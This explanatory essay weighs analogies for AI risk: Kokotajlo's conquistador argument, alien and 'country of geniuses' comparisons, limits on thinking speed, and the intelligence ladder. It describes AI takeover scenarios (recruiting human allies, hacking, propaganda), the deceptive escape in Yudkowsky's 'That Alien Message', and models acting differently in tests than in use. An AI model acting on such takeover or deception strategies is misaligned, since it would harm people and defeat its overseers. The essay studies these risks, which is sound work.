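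Kokotajlo replies that the important date is when the losers run out of realistic chances to reverse their defeat. If nobody could have driven the Spaniards out after 1521, the Aztecs had lost by then, even if their grandchildren still had local rulers. He adds that if Cortés doesn't count as a conqueror, neither does Alexander the Great. That seems fair, and for people worried about AI it makes a slow takeover more alarming, because they might not notice when their last chance had gone. But it somewhat weakens the claim that the conquests were fast. The Incas could still destroy whole columns of Spanish troops several years after the ambush that captured Atahualpa, so their last chance came much later.

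The surviving accounts are a further problem, because conquistadors wrote to the Spanish crown to ask for rewards and had every reason to make their own deeds sound bold and their allies unimportant. One example is the story that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god, which Francisco López de Gómara published decades after the events, having interviewed returning conquistadors. Kokotajlo's essay rejects the story, as does the historian Camilla Townsend, who works with accounts written in the Aztecs' own language and gives far more weight to Spanish technology.

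This affects Kokotajlo's argument most where he relies on the conquerors' "strategic and diplomatic cunning", because much of the evidence that Cortés was cunning comes from Cortés himself. Kokotajlo had predicted that the Aztecs would turn out to have been worse at diplomacy, but when he scored his predictions, he marked that one "unclear". The Aztecs' skill at gathering information about the Spaniards also surprised him.

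### Which expeditions are missing?

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked only the successes. He replied that three such conquerors from one small corner of Europe within thirty years could hardly be a coincidence, and that there were few failures to count. The Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas, and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean where they could have tried and failed. He also hadn't heard of Albuquerque when he began, but predicted from the other two cases that a third must exist and found it by searching.

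The successful prediction is only weak evidence, because he was looking for a success and would have passed over a defeat. When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. He also thought it likely that some attempts to conquer India had failed.

Several failures are well known. In 1517, two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed on the Maya coast with about 110 men, and Maya warriors killed around half of them. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had surprised in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553 and kept much of their land until the nineteenth century. Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. Albuquerque himself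 took part in a failed attack on the Indian port of Calicut in 1510.

Narváez's failure is weaker evidence for a critic than the Maya, Mapuche and Chinese victories. He found no empire to seize, and hunger did more than fighting to ruin his expedition. In the other cases, the defenders beat a European force that had come to fight or to settle.

Later invasions varied just as much. According to *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, by a self-described layperson, the Māori of New Zealand quickly bought firearms, built sophisticated fortifications and held off larger British forces in several battles. They lost most of their land, but they kept more of it, and more legal recognition, than Aboriginal Australians, whose land the British treated as unowned. The Māori had leaders who could negotiate for large groups. The British also arrived about fifty years later than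 in Australia, when British opinion had become more squeamish about colonization.

To make a fair sample, a researcher would have to decide which expeditions to include before looking at the results. They might list every European expedition of fewer than 2,000 men between 1490 and 1600 that tried to take territory from a much larger society. For each, they would record its allies, whether an epidemic was under way, and who held the territory one, ten and fifty years later. Kokotajlo's three stories are compatible with a success rate of 50%, if three of six expeditions succeeded, or 5%, if three of sixty did.

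The lower figure is consistent with his claim, which is only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". A low success rate can also be dangerous if there are many attempts. With a 5% chance each time, twenty independent attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Attempts by AI systems wouldn't be independent, though, because a failed attempt would warn people about the next one, and the Incas had no such warning.

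### Do these cases concern intelligence?

The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, and Kokotajlo doesn't claim they were. He calls their enemies "pretty smart" and says the two sides differed in technology and experience.

Kokotajlo separates the two with a thought experiment. Suppose Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. The Spaniards also had practice at invading unfamiliar societies, first in the Canary Islands and then in the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast. Pizarro even questioned Cortés before setting out. The Incas had heard nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs, so they let Pizarro through their defences and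 walked into his trap.

Kokotajlo later offered Japan as a contrast. When an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force the country to trade, the Japanese government already knew from a Dutch warning that it was coming. The man in charge stayed away from the visitors. Japan kept its independence and modernized. Kokotajlo doesn't think this knowledge was the main reason, but he would bet that it helped.

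The military historian Bret Devereaux disagrees about the technology. He thinks the peoples of the Americas were thousands of years behind in weapons and tactics, and that horses, steel or disciplined formations would each probably have been decisive. A Roman legion could have had many of the same advantages if it could have got there. As evidence of a smaller gap, Kokotajlo noted that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cotton, which was more comfortable and almost as good. If Devereaux is right, the Spaniards had a very large lead in military technology, so the American cases don't show what a modest lead can do.

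Supporters of the analogy think the equal intelligence of the two sides strengthens their argument. If better equipment and more experience were enough to bring down empires, an AI that was also more intelligent should need even less of a head start. Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence might bring the same benefits as experience. He adds that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning after all, his conclusion is "even stronger", because they won with less.

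Critics reply that a comparison between equally intelligent groups can't show what more intelligence would do. The conquistadors brought their horses, steel and ships, whereas an AI would have to invent equivalents, or persuade people to build them, while people were watching.

The critics are right that the conquests don't support the idea that intelligence produces power. But Kokotajlo was mainly answering people who thought an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined, and his cases count against that view even with the allies, epidemics and civil war taken into account. A party much weaker than its opponents can win if it recruits some of them and strikes at the right moment. The capability claim also requires showing that a superintelligence could gain an advantage like the conquistadors' before people noticed and responded. It is unclear which side would have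 the advantage in experience. An AI trained on human writing would know a great deal about how people behave, and people would never have faced a superintelligence, but they would know what Cortés and Pizarro did, which the Incas did not.

### The Aztecs in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares use the fall of the Aztecs to illustrate how they expect a superintelligence to attack, with strange technology that people hadn't thought possible. "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns," they write in their chapter "We'd Lose", which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes the example the same way, with the Aztecs confidently awaiting invaders whose guns they know nothing about.

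This example overstates the historical importance of guns, though it fairly illustrates that people can lose to a weapon they had no way of imagining. The Spaniards did most of their fighting with swords, and Kokotajlo estimates that their handguns took about two minutes to reload. After reading Prescott, he ranked guns below horses, steel armour and steel weapons, and thought the small warships on the lake might rank higher still. Within a few battles, the Aztecs also learned how cannons and cavalry worked, but they never quite mastered the pike, which Kokotajlo thinks would have helped them most against horsemen.

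Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to expect technology that seems like magic, whereas Kokotajlo thinks an AI might take over without any new physical technology. It might rely on better software for drones, hacking and propaganda and, above all, on human allies. If he is right, people could be in danger even from an AI that couldn't build miraculous weapons.

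## Is advanced AI like the arrival of an alien civilization?

In The Independent in 2014, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek imagined a superior civilization that gives humanity decades of notice before it arrives, unlike Cortés, who landed in Mexico almost unannounced. They used the story to argue that experts were doing too little about a technology with "incalculable benefits and risks". They didn't suggest that the visitors were hostile or that people would lose a war with them. The University of Cambridge (2014) announced the article as a call for more research on the possible risks of AI.

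Russell told the story again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as an exchange of emails. The aliens write that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. He also noted that people have some influence over AI, but none over aliens. Preparing for AI is therefore more worthwhile, because it can change the AI as well as humanity.

The argument applies to friendly visitors too, since people would need to write laws and strengthen institutions for any powerful newcomer. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends steps of this kind, such as removing the bureaucracy that keeps governments from using advanced AI tools and starting work early on the rights of digital beings and property claims in space.

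Hawking did think that real aliens would be dangerous. The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, quotes his 2010 warning that "we only have to look at ourselves" to see what intelligent life might become. That warning is about the motives of creatures that evolved as people did, and the argument in the 2014 article doesn't depend on it.

The comparison is weakest in assuming that the aliens have told us when they will arrive. People who study AI disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive, and when. Someone who gives it only a 10% chance of arriving in the next few decades can still favour preparing for it. How much to spend would depend on that chance and on whether such early work would help.

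### The eleventh century against the twenty-first

Yudkowsky used similar images to argue that people would lose a conflict with advanced AI. In a March 2023 article for *Time* magazine, he called for a worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. He compared humanity's position to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century" and asked readers to picture "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", which starts out confined to computers.

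These analogies depend on different advantages. People in the eleventh century had the same kind of brains as people today, but a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one because it has a thousand years of additional knowledge and the mines, refineries and factories that turn knowledge into aircraft. Cut off from those factories, it would soon run out of fuel and ammunition. So this example shows how much a lead in technology matters, as the conquest of Mexico did on a smaller scale, but not how a newcomer would get that lead.

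Yudkowsky's second image suggests that the newcomer could gain such a lead by thinking fast. A year lasts about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a year in about 32 seconds. It would experience a thousand years, roughly the gap between the two armies, in just under nine hours.

A millionfold speed advantage is a guess about future machines. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote more than 500 times as fast as the elite debaters, but writing speed doesn't measure how fast it thinks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

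### What can't speed shorten?

Over the last thousand years, people dug mines, built ships, ran experiments and waited for one another, as well as thinking. The table shows how long some ordinary waits would seem to a faster mind.

| Wait | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute for a person to reply | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.9 years |
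| Twelve hours for cells to grow | 5 days | 50 days | about 1,400 years |
| One year for a medical trial | 10 years | 100 years | 1 million years |

Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of a project, and that a new mind thinks k times faster but can't shorten anything else. The project then takes

(1 − f) + f/k

of the original time. If thinking is 90% of the work and k is a million, the project still takes just over a tenth of the original time. The mind is a million times faster, but the project is only ten times faster. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

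Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) reaches a similar figure for biology by a different route. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years. Some discoveries must also wait for tools that earlier discoveries provide.

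But f isn't fixed, because a clever researcher can find ways to avoid waiting. Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for some 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes, and most of that delay came from a missing idea. An AI could also run many experiments at once, or find a test on cells that replaces a slower test on animals. Some of his readers thought his estimate far too low, because AI might put more intellectual work into removing each obstacle than humanity has ever put into any subject.

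A hostile AI might also choose projects that involve little waiting. A computer responds to an intruder in a fraction of a second, so the AI's speed would help it much more with breaking into a network than with building a factory.

### Humanity as the fast mind

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* reverses the usual roles. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one each second, by a factor of exactly 256. After about a month and a half, people have recorded 4,194,304 changes, or half a megabyte of data.

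They soon notice that the signal forms groups of 32 bits, arranged in 256 rows of 512. The grid looks like a picture, but not an ordinary flat one, because neighbours in a row differ less than neighbours in a column. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid either shows objects in a five-dimensional space or encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops step by step under fixed rules. To guard against theories that fit only the data they came from, researchers show bright students just the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the rest.

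A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to disprove the automaton theory. The third shows how the objects accelerate. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as physicists expect. The grids are frames of a video, and the aliens filming it are slow and not very bright. Over the following ages, humanity learns how the aliens think, pretends to be stupid, and persuades them to give humans access to their internet. Humanity then tricks one of the aliens into mixing the contents of vials that arrive by post, which produces tiny machines that humans control. The takeover lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, a difference in speed of about 60 billion to one.

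Readers of the story side with the fast mind, and its cunning seems reasonable to them because they would want to escape too. The story makes the claim about capability vivid, but it doesn't support the claim about motive, since the prisoners are people with human reasons for escaping.

The story does account for the limits of speed. The humans can't do anything "at a reasonable speed" until they have their machines, which they can't get without the aliens' laboratories and an accomplice. If one step in those laboratories takes an hour, humanity waits about seven million years. The plan succeeds because nobody notices it and because machines that build better machines turn out to be possible in the aliens' world.

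### Could a mind get general relativity from an apple?

Yudkowsky concluded from the story that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory might not be its leading one, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He thought a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

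Yudkowsky accepted that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so n bits could pick out one possibility among 2ⁿ. That limit is very high, since a single grid in the story contains over four million bits, whereas the equations of known physics would probably fit in a few thousand. But he also noted that repeated information adds nothing, and that a bit that has no correlation with a quantity gives no information about it.

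titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish at odds and who is a computational physicist, published a reply in 2023 that turns mostly on these exceptions. He agreed that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. From two images of an apple that had turned slightly, it might work out that there are solid objects in three dimensions. A third would show that movement can speed up. After that, each frame would mostly repeat what the earlier ones had shown.

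The trouble is that many theories predict the same frames. For two theories A and B and data D, probability theory gives

P(A | D)/P(B | D) = P(A)/P(B) × P(D | A)/P(D | B).

If both theories predict the frames equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the frames give no reason to prefer either. titotal's examples include a camera on an accelerating spaceship and ground that pulls on everything near it. To prefer Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that an enormous mass, the Earth, was almost entirely out of view.

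Newton held that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side would seem to count against him, because their attraction is too weak to see. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because he forgot to divide by the apple's mass, but this doesn't affect his point.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure this kind of attraction in 1798, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with heavy lead balls and shield it from draughts.

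General relativity is harder still to detect. Near the Earth's surface, its predictions differ from Newton's by a fraction of roughly

GM/(Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. That is less than one part in a billion, while a webcam image a thousand pixels tall locates an apple to about one part in a thousand. Astronomers found evidence for the theory in a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, and in starlight that bends as it passes the sun.

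titotal then revealed that his own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity. Some readers replied that a real photograph holds more clues than the fall itself, such as shadows, colours and the way water drops bend light. Others doubted that an ordinary camera would record the fine details that matter.

Titotal is right to reject the stronger reading, in which the AI would have good reason to believe general relativity, but the weaker reading is still plausible. Einstein started from the idea that gravity feels the same as riding in an accelerating box, which is one of titotal's rival explanations, so a powerful enough mind might get from there to the equations as a possibility. It couldn't tell whether they were true, so it couldn't rely on them to build anything.

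As titotal acknowledges, real AI systems don't start from three frames. They are trained on physics textbooks, which already include general relativity. The limit matters for facts that nobody has recorded, such as how an untested virus spreads or whether a new machine works. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Google Brain, criticizes people who imagine superintelligences drawing impossible conclusions from almost no data. Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story learn a lot from the aliens' own physics papers.

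### A country of geniuses

Amodei's 2024 essay also introduced the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used it mainly to describe benefits, such as faster cures for disease. In January 2026, he turned it into a warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when about 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. The adviser has to report on them.

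Fortune (2026) described this country as having the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Amodei's claim is stronger, since his geniuses surpass the winners and think faster. He gives inconsistent figures for their speed, which is 10 to 100 times human speed in his definition, "hundreds of times" in a later passage, and ten mental steps for each human one in the thought experiment.

The adviser has five worries. The country might be hostile. It might obey anyone, including terrorists. A dictator or a company might own it and use it to seize power. It might trade peacefully but put enormous numbers of people out of work. It might change the world so fast that societies become unstable. Only the first worry requires an AI with bad motives of its own, so the comparison can justify alarm even for someone who rejects the claim about motives.

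Amodei concludes that a competent adviser might call this the most serious threat to national security in a century. Like the 2014 message, this is an argument for preparing, but the notice is a year or two instead of decades. He thinks humanity's chances are good if it acts carefully. He calls the analogy imperfect because AI systems could have a much wider range of motives than people, from complete obedience to something very strange.

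### Immigrants who travel at the speed of light

At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to a more familiar kind of newcomer, immigrants. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told leaders that their countries would soon face millions of AI immigrants who need no visas. He said they would bring benefits, including AI doctors and teachers, but would also take jobs, transform local culture and probably be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States.

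Harari was leading up to the question of whether countries will recognize AIs as legal persons that can own property, sue and run companies. Companies already have this status in many places, and so does a river in New Zealand, but people make decisions on their behalf, whereas an AI could make its own. He thinks countries have to decide soon, because in ten years somebody else will have decided for them.

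Comparing AI to immigrants suits this purpose better than comparing it to invaders, because immigrants arrive gradually, many at employers' invitation, and governments choose what rights to give them. But some of the comparison's emotional force comes from fears about human immigrants, which Harari said might not be true of all of them. "Loyalty" is also a misleading word for an AI that a foreign company can retrain or switch off, because the company controls it much as it would a branch office.

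### Aliens who learned from people

Both newer comparisons include features of AI that the alien story leaves out. Aliens would bring their own ships and power supply, whereas early AI systems depend on people for their computers and electricity. Amodei replies that an AI without a body could still take over robots and vehicles, or direct people it had never met. It would have to do this without its owners stopping it.

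AI also learns from human culture. Amodei reports that models learn a vast range of humanlike motives and "personas" from the writing they train on, and that later training seems mostly to select among these rather than create a new goal. He therefore rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power. Learning from human culture is a major difference between AI and aliens, but it is only partly reassuring, because human writing includes villains and many stories about machines that rebel. In the study by Betley and colleagues, the model's statement that AI should enslave humans sounded like a line from one of those stories. A critic could add that a model can behave like a person without being like one inside, just as a sober actor can play a drunk.

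Amodei's geniuses also appear all at once, whereas AI improves in stages, so people can study a weaker system before they face a stronger one. How much they learn about the stronger one depends on how similarly the two behave. Amodei warns that models can act differently in tests and in real use, so a fault might appear only after testing.

AI is also not a single party. Several companies and countries are building it, and part of Patel's podcast interview with Amodei is about why China and America can't both have a country of geniuses. Rival systems might check one another, but they might also push their owners into taking risks. Copies of the same model could cooperate more closely than any human alliance. Comparing AI to one civilization arriving with one plan leaves out these possibilities.

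### Descendants instead of invaders

In essays from 2023, including one for *Quillette*, Robin Hanson argued that people should see AIs as their descendants rather than as aliens. He called them "mind children", a phrase he took from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He reasoned that people will make AIs, train them on human culture and fit them into jobs and institutions designed for humans, so AIs will have far more in common with their makers than aliens would.

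Hanson also argued that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future. Each generation differs from the last even without machines, and people from a thousand years ago would be appalled by many modern values. He thinks that if people accept that their great-great-grandchildren will be strange to them and will eventually hold all the power, they need a better reason than strangeness to object to AI.

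One reply is that descendants may not resemble their ancestors in the ways that matter. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, evolution produced people who enjoy sucralose. Human culture could likewise produce an AI that cares about something no human would value. Scott Alexander raised another difficulty in a 2024 essay about people who would welcome AI successors. Those successors might not be conscious, and then nobody would enjoy the future they inherited.

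The other main reply is that the change could harm people who are alive when it happens. Values usually drift over many generations, and parents die of old age before their descendants become unrecognizable. If AI brought the same amount of change within a decade or two, today's adults would have to live under it, and they might not survive it. Hanson's comparison gives people a reason to tolerate successors whose values differ from theirs, but not to accept being killed by them, any more than parents have to accept being killed by their children.

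## How far above human intelligence could a machine go?

The comparisons with ants and alien civilizations assume a mind far more intelligent than a human. The usual argument that such minds are possible (the headroom claim) is the ladder of intelligence.

The ladder consists of two drawings. The first is a line from the village idiot on the left to Einstein on the right, which is roughly how people rank one another in everyday life. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end, with the last two side by side, and the line continues far to the right. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, reproduced on Read the Sequences, explains why he moved Einstein. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so they are close together "in the space of brain designs", and he thought a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. He suggested the planet-sized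 "Jupiter brain" of science fiction for the right-hand side, but admitted that fiction isn't evidence.

Bostrom redrew the diagram in his 2014 book and adapted it in a TED talk to describe how AI would progress over time. In Amara's transcript of the talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, AI starts at zero and takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee and still more to reach the village idiot. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", he says, naming a leading physicist in place of Einstein. He compares AI to a train that won't stop at "Humanville Station".

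The blogger Tim Urban brought the idea to a large online audience with *The artificial intelligence revolution* (2015), which replaced the line with a staircase. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quotes his claim that a machine just two steps above people could do things they would never understand, even if it tried to explain, in the same way that chimpanzees can't grasp that skyscrapers can be built. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, quotes a passage in which Urban has an AI climb the stairs through the kind of intelligence explosion that Good described, with each improvement making the next one easier.

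The diagram therefore combines three claims: people differ little from one another, much higher levels are possible, and AI will quickly cross the human range, from a weak human performer to the best human. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, people might be very similar and already close to the limit of what any mind can do, or they might differ enormously while much higher levels are still possible.

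### Do similar brains mean similar ability?

Human brains are very similar, but this doesn't show how hard it is to build a better one. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some can reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon because somebody has already designed a fast car. Someone building a car from scratch has no such design, so even after matching the slowest rocket car, they may need a long time to match the fastest.

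Harmful mutations may impair brains as the broken tank impairs the car. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence even if the best human brain were very hard to improve on. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of dead people long ago and did not quickly reach that of living people. A commenter objected that electrical activity is what matters, and dead brains have none. Grace agreed that this difference is important and said her point was that two brains can be similar in structure and still differ in ways that matter a great deal.

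Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, accepts in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that the gap in intelligence between Einstein and the village idiot is small compared with the gap between a human and a mouse. But he denies that we can infer from this how long AI will take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, partly because people like Einstein are so rare.

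Performance also varies much more than anatomy does. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies are built almost the same way. AI Impacts acknowledges that training and other skills may explain some of the variation in mental performance. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum discussion, suggests that in many skills the typical practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the world's best. So although people's brains differ little, it is doubtful that their abilities differ as little.

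### How long did AI take to cross the human range?

AI Impacts tested the claim about speed by looking at tasks on which AI has already reached or passed top human performance. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) covers the 49 years from 1957, when a program had an Elo rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner, to 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and passed Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall. The 1957 rating comes from a book by Hans Moravec that doesn't seem to give a source for it.

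Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, did the same for Go. The group also covered draughts in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the computer game StarCraft in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and recognizing objects in photographs, using a large image collection called ImageNet.

| Task | AI reached beginner level | AI reached top human level | Years between |
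|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | between about 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | about 1998 | about 2019 (high professional level) | about 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The first four results contradict Bostrom's timetable. Chess and StarCraft programs were about as good as human beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, so nearly all the work of getting them to champion level took place within the human range.

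ImageNet fits the timetable much better, since AI took more than 14 years to reach beginner level and only three more to reach the top human level. But the human results come from only a few people. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020), AI Impacts had five people try the task, and the median participant labelled 19% of the pictures wrong. A program called AlexNet got 15.3% wrong in 2012. The top human level comes from one person who practised on hundreds of pictures and then got 5.1% wrong, which a program beat in 2015 with 4.5%. People don't compete at labelling photographs as they do at chess, so the best possible human might do considerably better than 5.1%.

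Board games may also exaggerate the range of human ability. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander imagines a girl whose powerful computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow. People may use their brains about as inefficiently when they play chess. The worst players would then be close to the bottom of what is possible, and the range from worst to best would look wide. The range should be narrower for tasks that brains evolved to do, such as seeing. Alexander wasn't fully convinced by this explanation, because driving relies on seeing and moving, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

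### The answer depends on the unit

How long machines took to reach the level of the best humans depends heavily on the starting point. In 1997, the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In September 2015, no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, but by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. Slate Star Codex points out that this can count as twenty years of progress or as six months. In chess, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a rating list that begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631. By 2005 a program on the list had passed the best humans, so counting from 1984, it took 21 years instead of 49.

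The way we compare abilities can also change which gap looks larger. Biologists use the encephalization quotient to compare an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and humans score three times as high as chimpanzees, so the gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio. But the differences are 2 and 5, so the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger if we subtract. The quotient is a poor measure of intelligence, but even with a better one we would have to choose between ratios and differences.

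Even in chess, which has a good scale for skill, the diagram changes with the unit. The human range, from a beginner's Elo rating of 800 to Carlsen's record, is 2,082 points, about two and a half times Stockfish's lead over Carlsen. On this scale, the Einstein of chess belongs far to the right of the village idiot, as Hofstadter said of the original drawing. But if the unit is expected score per game, a beginner can expect 0.0006% against Carlsen and Carlsen can expect 0.9% against Stockfish, so both are practically hopeless against the stronger player.

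The Elo ratings of chess programs show no sudden burst of progress at the human level. Programs gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best was rated 3558.

Years are also an unreliable unit, because a year of work on AI in 1960 involved far fewer people and much weaker computers than a year today. If effort keeps growing, AI will cross later stretches of any scale faster, even if they are just as wide.

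### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

Recent AI systems have improved much faster than the old chess programs on some tests. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best AI score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

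Those scores come from different versions of the test. The first is for the original 50 problems. A corrected version with 43 problems replaced them on 12 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early failures may have been caused by errors in the test. Tier 4 also covers only the top of the human range. Most adults would score zero, so an AI that scored 5% in 2025 was already ahead of them. In 14 months, AI went from solving a few of the test's problems, which would challenge a specialist, to solving nearly all of them.

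ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small computer games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the aim. Humans can solve all of them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

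The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. The scores differ because of the "harness", the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which makes comparisons between companies' models fair. The harness for the higher score used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view. A model's position on the scale can therefore depend heavily on its harness, and the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is the better measure of progress over those months.

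### Do language models support the diagram?

Language models have performed within the human range for several years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and according to an editor's note in the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), it beat 89% of humans on the SAT, a test for applicants to American universities, and on two law exams.

A supporter of the diagram can point out that AI researchers, who started in the 1950s, took more than 65 years to build a model that could do this. If the best models exceed the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, they will have crossed the human range in about a tenth of that time. Models have already progressed this quickly in mathematics, going from ordinary exam questions to Tier 4 in a few years. The diagram has no dates, so Bostrom was wrong only about the "few moments".

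Critics can answer that this was the part that made the diagram alarming. In 2015 Grace described the view she was attacking as one in which AI won't "spend years being employable but cognitively limited", but language models have since done so. Metaculus's professional forecasters still beat the bots in the tournament that ended in April 2026, more than three years after GPT-4's release. Recent progress may also have been fast because of enormous spending, rather than because the range of human ability is narrow.

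Language models have not gained abilities in the order that both readings assume. Bostrom's example of mouse-level intelligence was finding a way through a cluttered environment, which GPT-4 could not do at all, even though it could pass law exams. The evidence counts against machines crossing the human range within moments, but it also suggests that the half century chess programs took is a poor guide to today's systems.

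### Is there a single scale?

Some critics reject the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single line. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects that Bostrom's graph treats intelligence like loudness, with a genius having more of it than a small animal. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks intelligence is many different abilities, which vary between people and between species. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

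*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, finds Kelly's objection unconvincing. One reason to agree is that two minds can be compared without a single scale. Suppose their scores for planning, memory and persuasion are (9, 8, 9) and (5, 6, 4). The first mind is better at all three, so we can rank them without deciding how much memory is worth relative to persuasion. A superintelligence would be ahead in this way on nearly all cognitive tasks. Kelly's objection matters more when the scores are (9, 2, 9) and (5, 6, 4), because which mind is better then depends on the abilities a situation requires.

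Current models are uneven in this way. In March 2026, the best of them scored 0.5% on games that people can solve, three years after GPT-4 beat most people on law exams. Slate Star Codex suggests that a machine can seem to be at a human level for years because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. If so, its average score is a poor guide to what it will do next, and fixing one weakness could make it much more capable overall.

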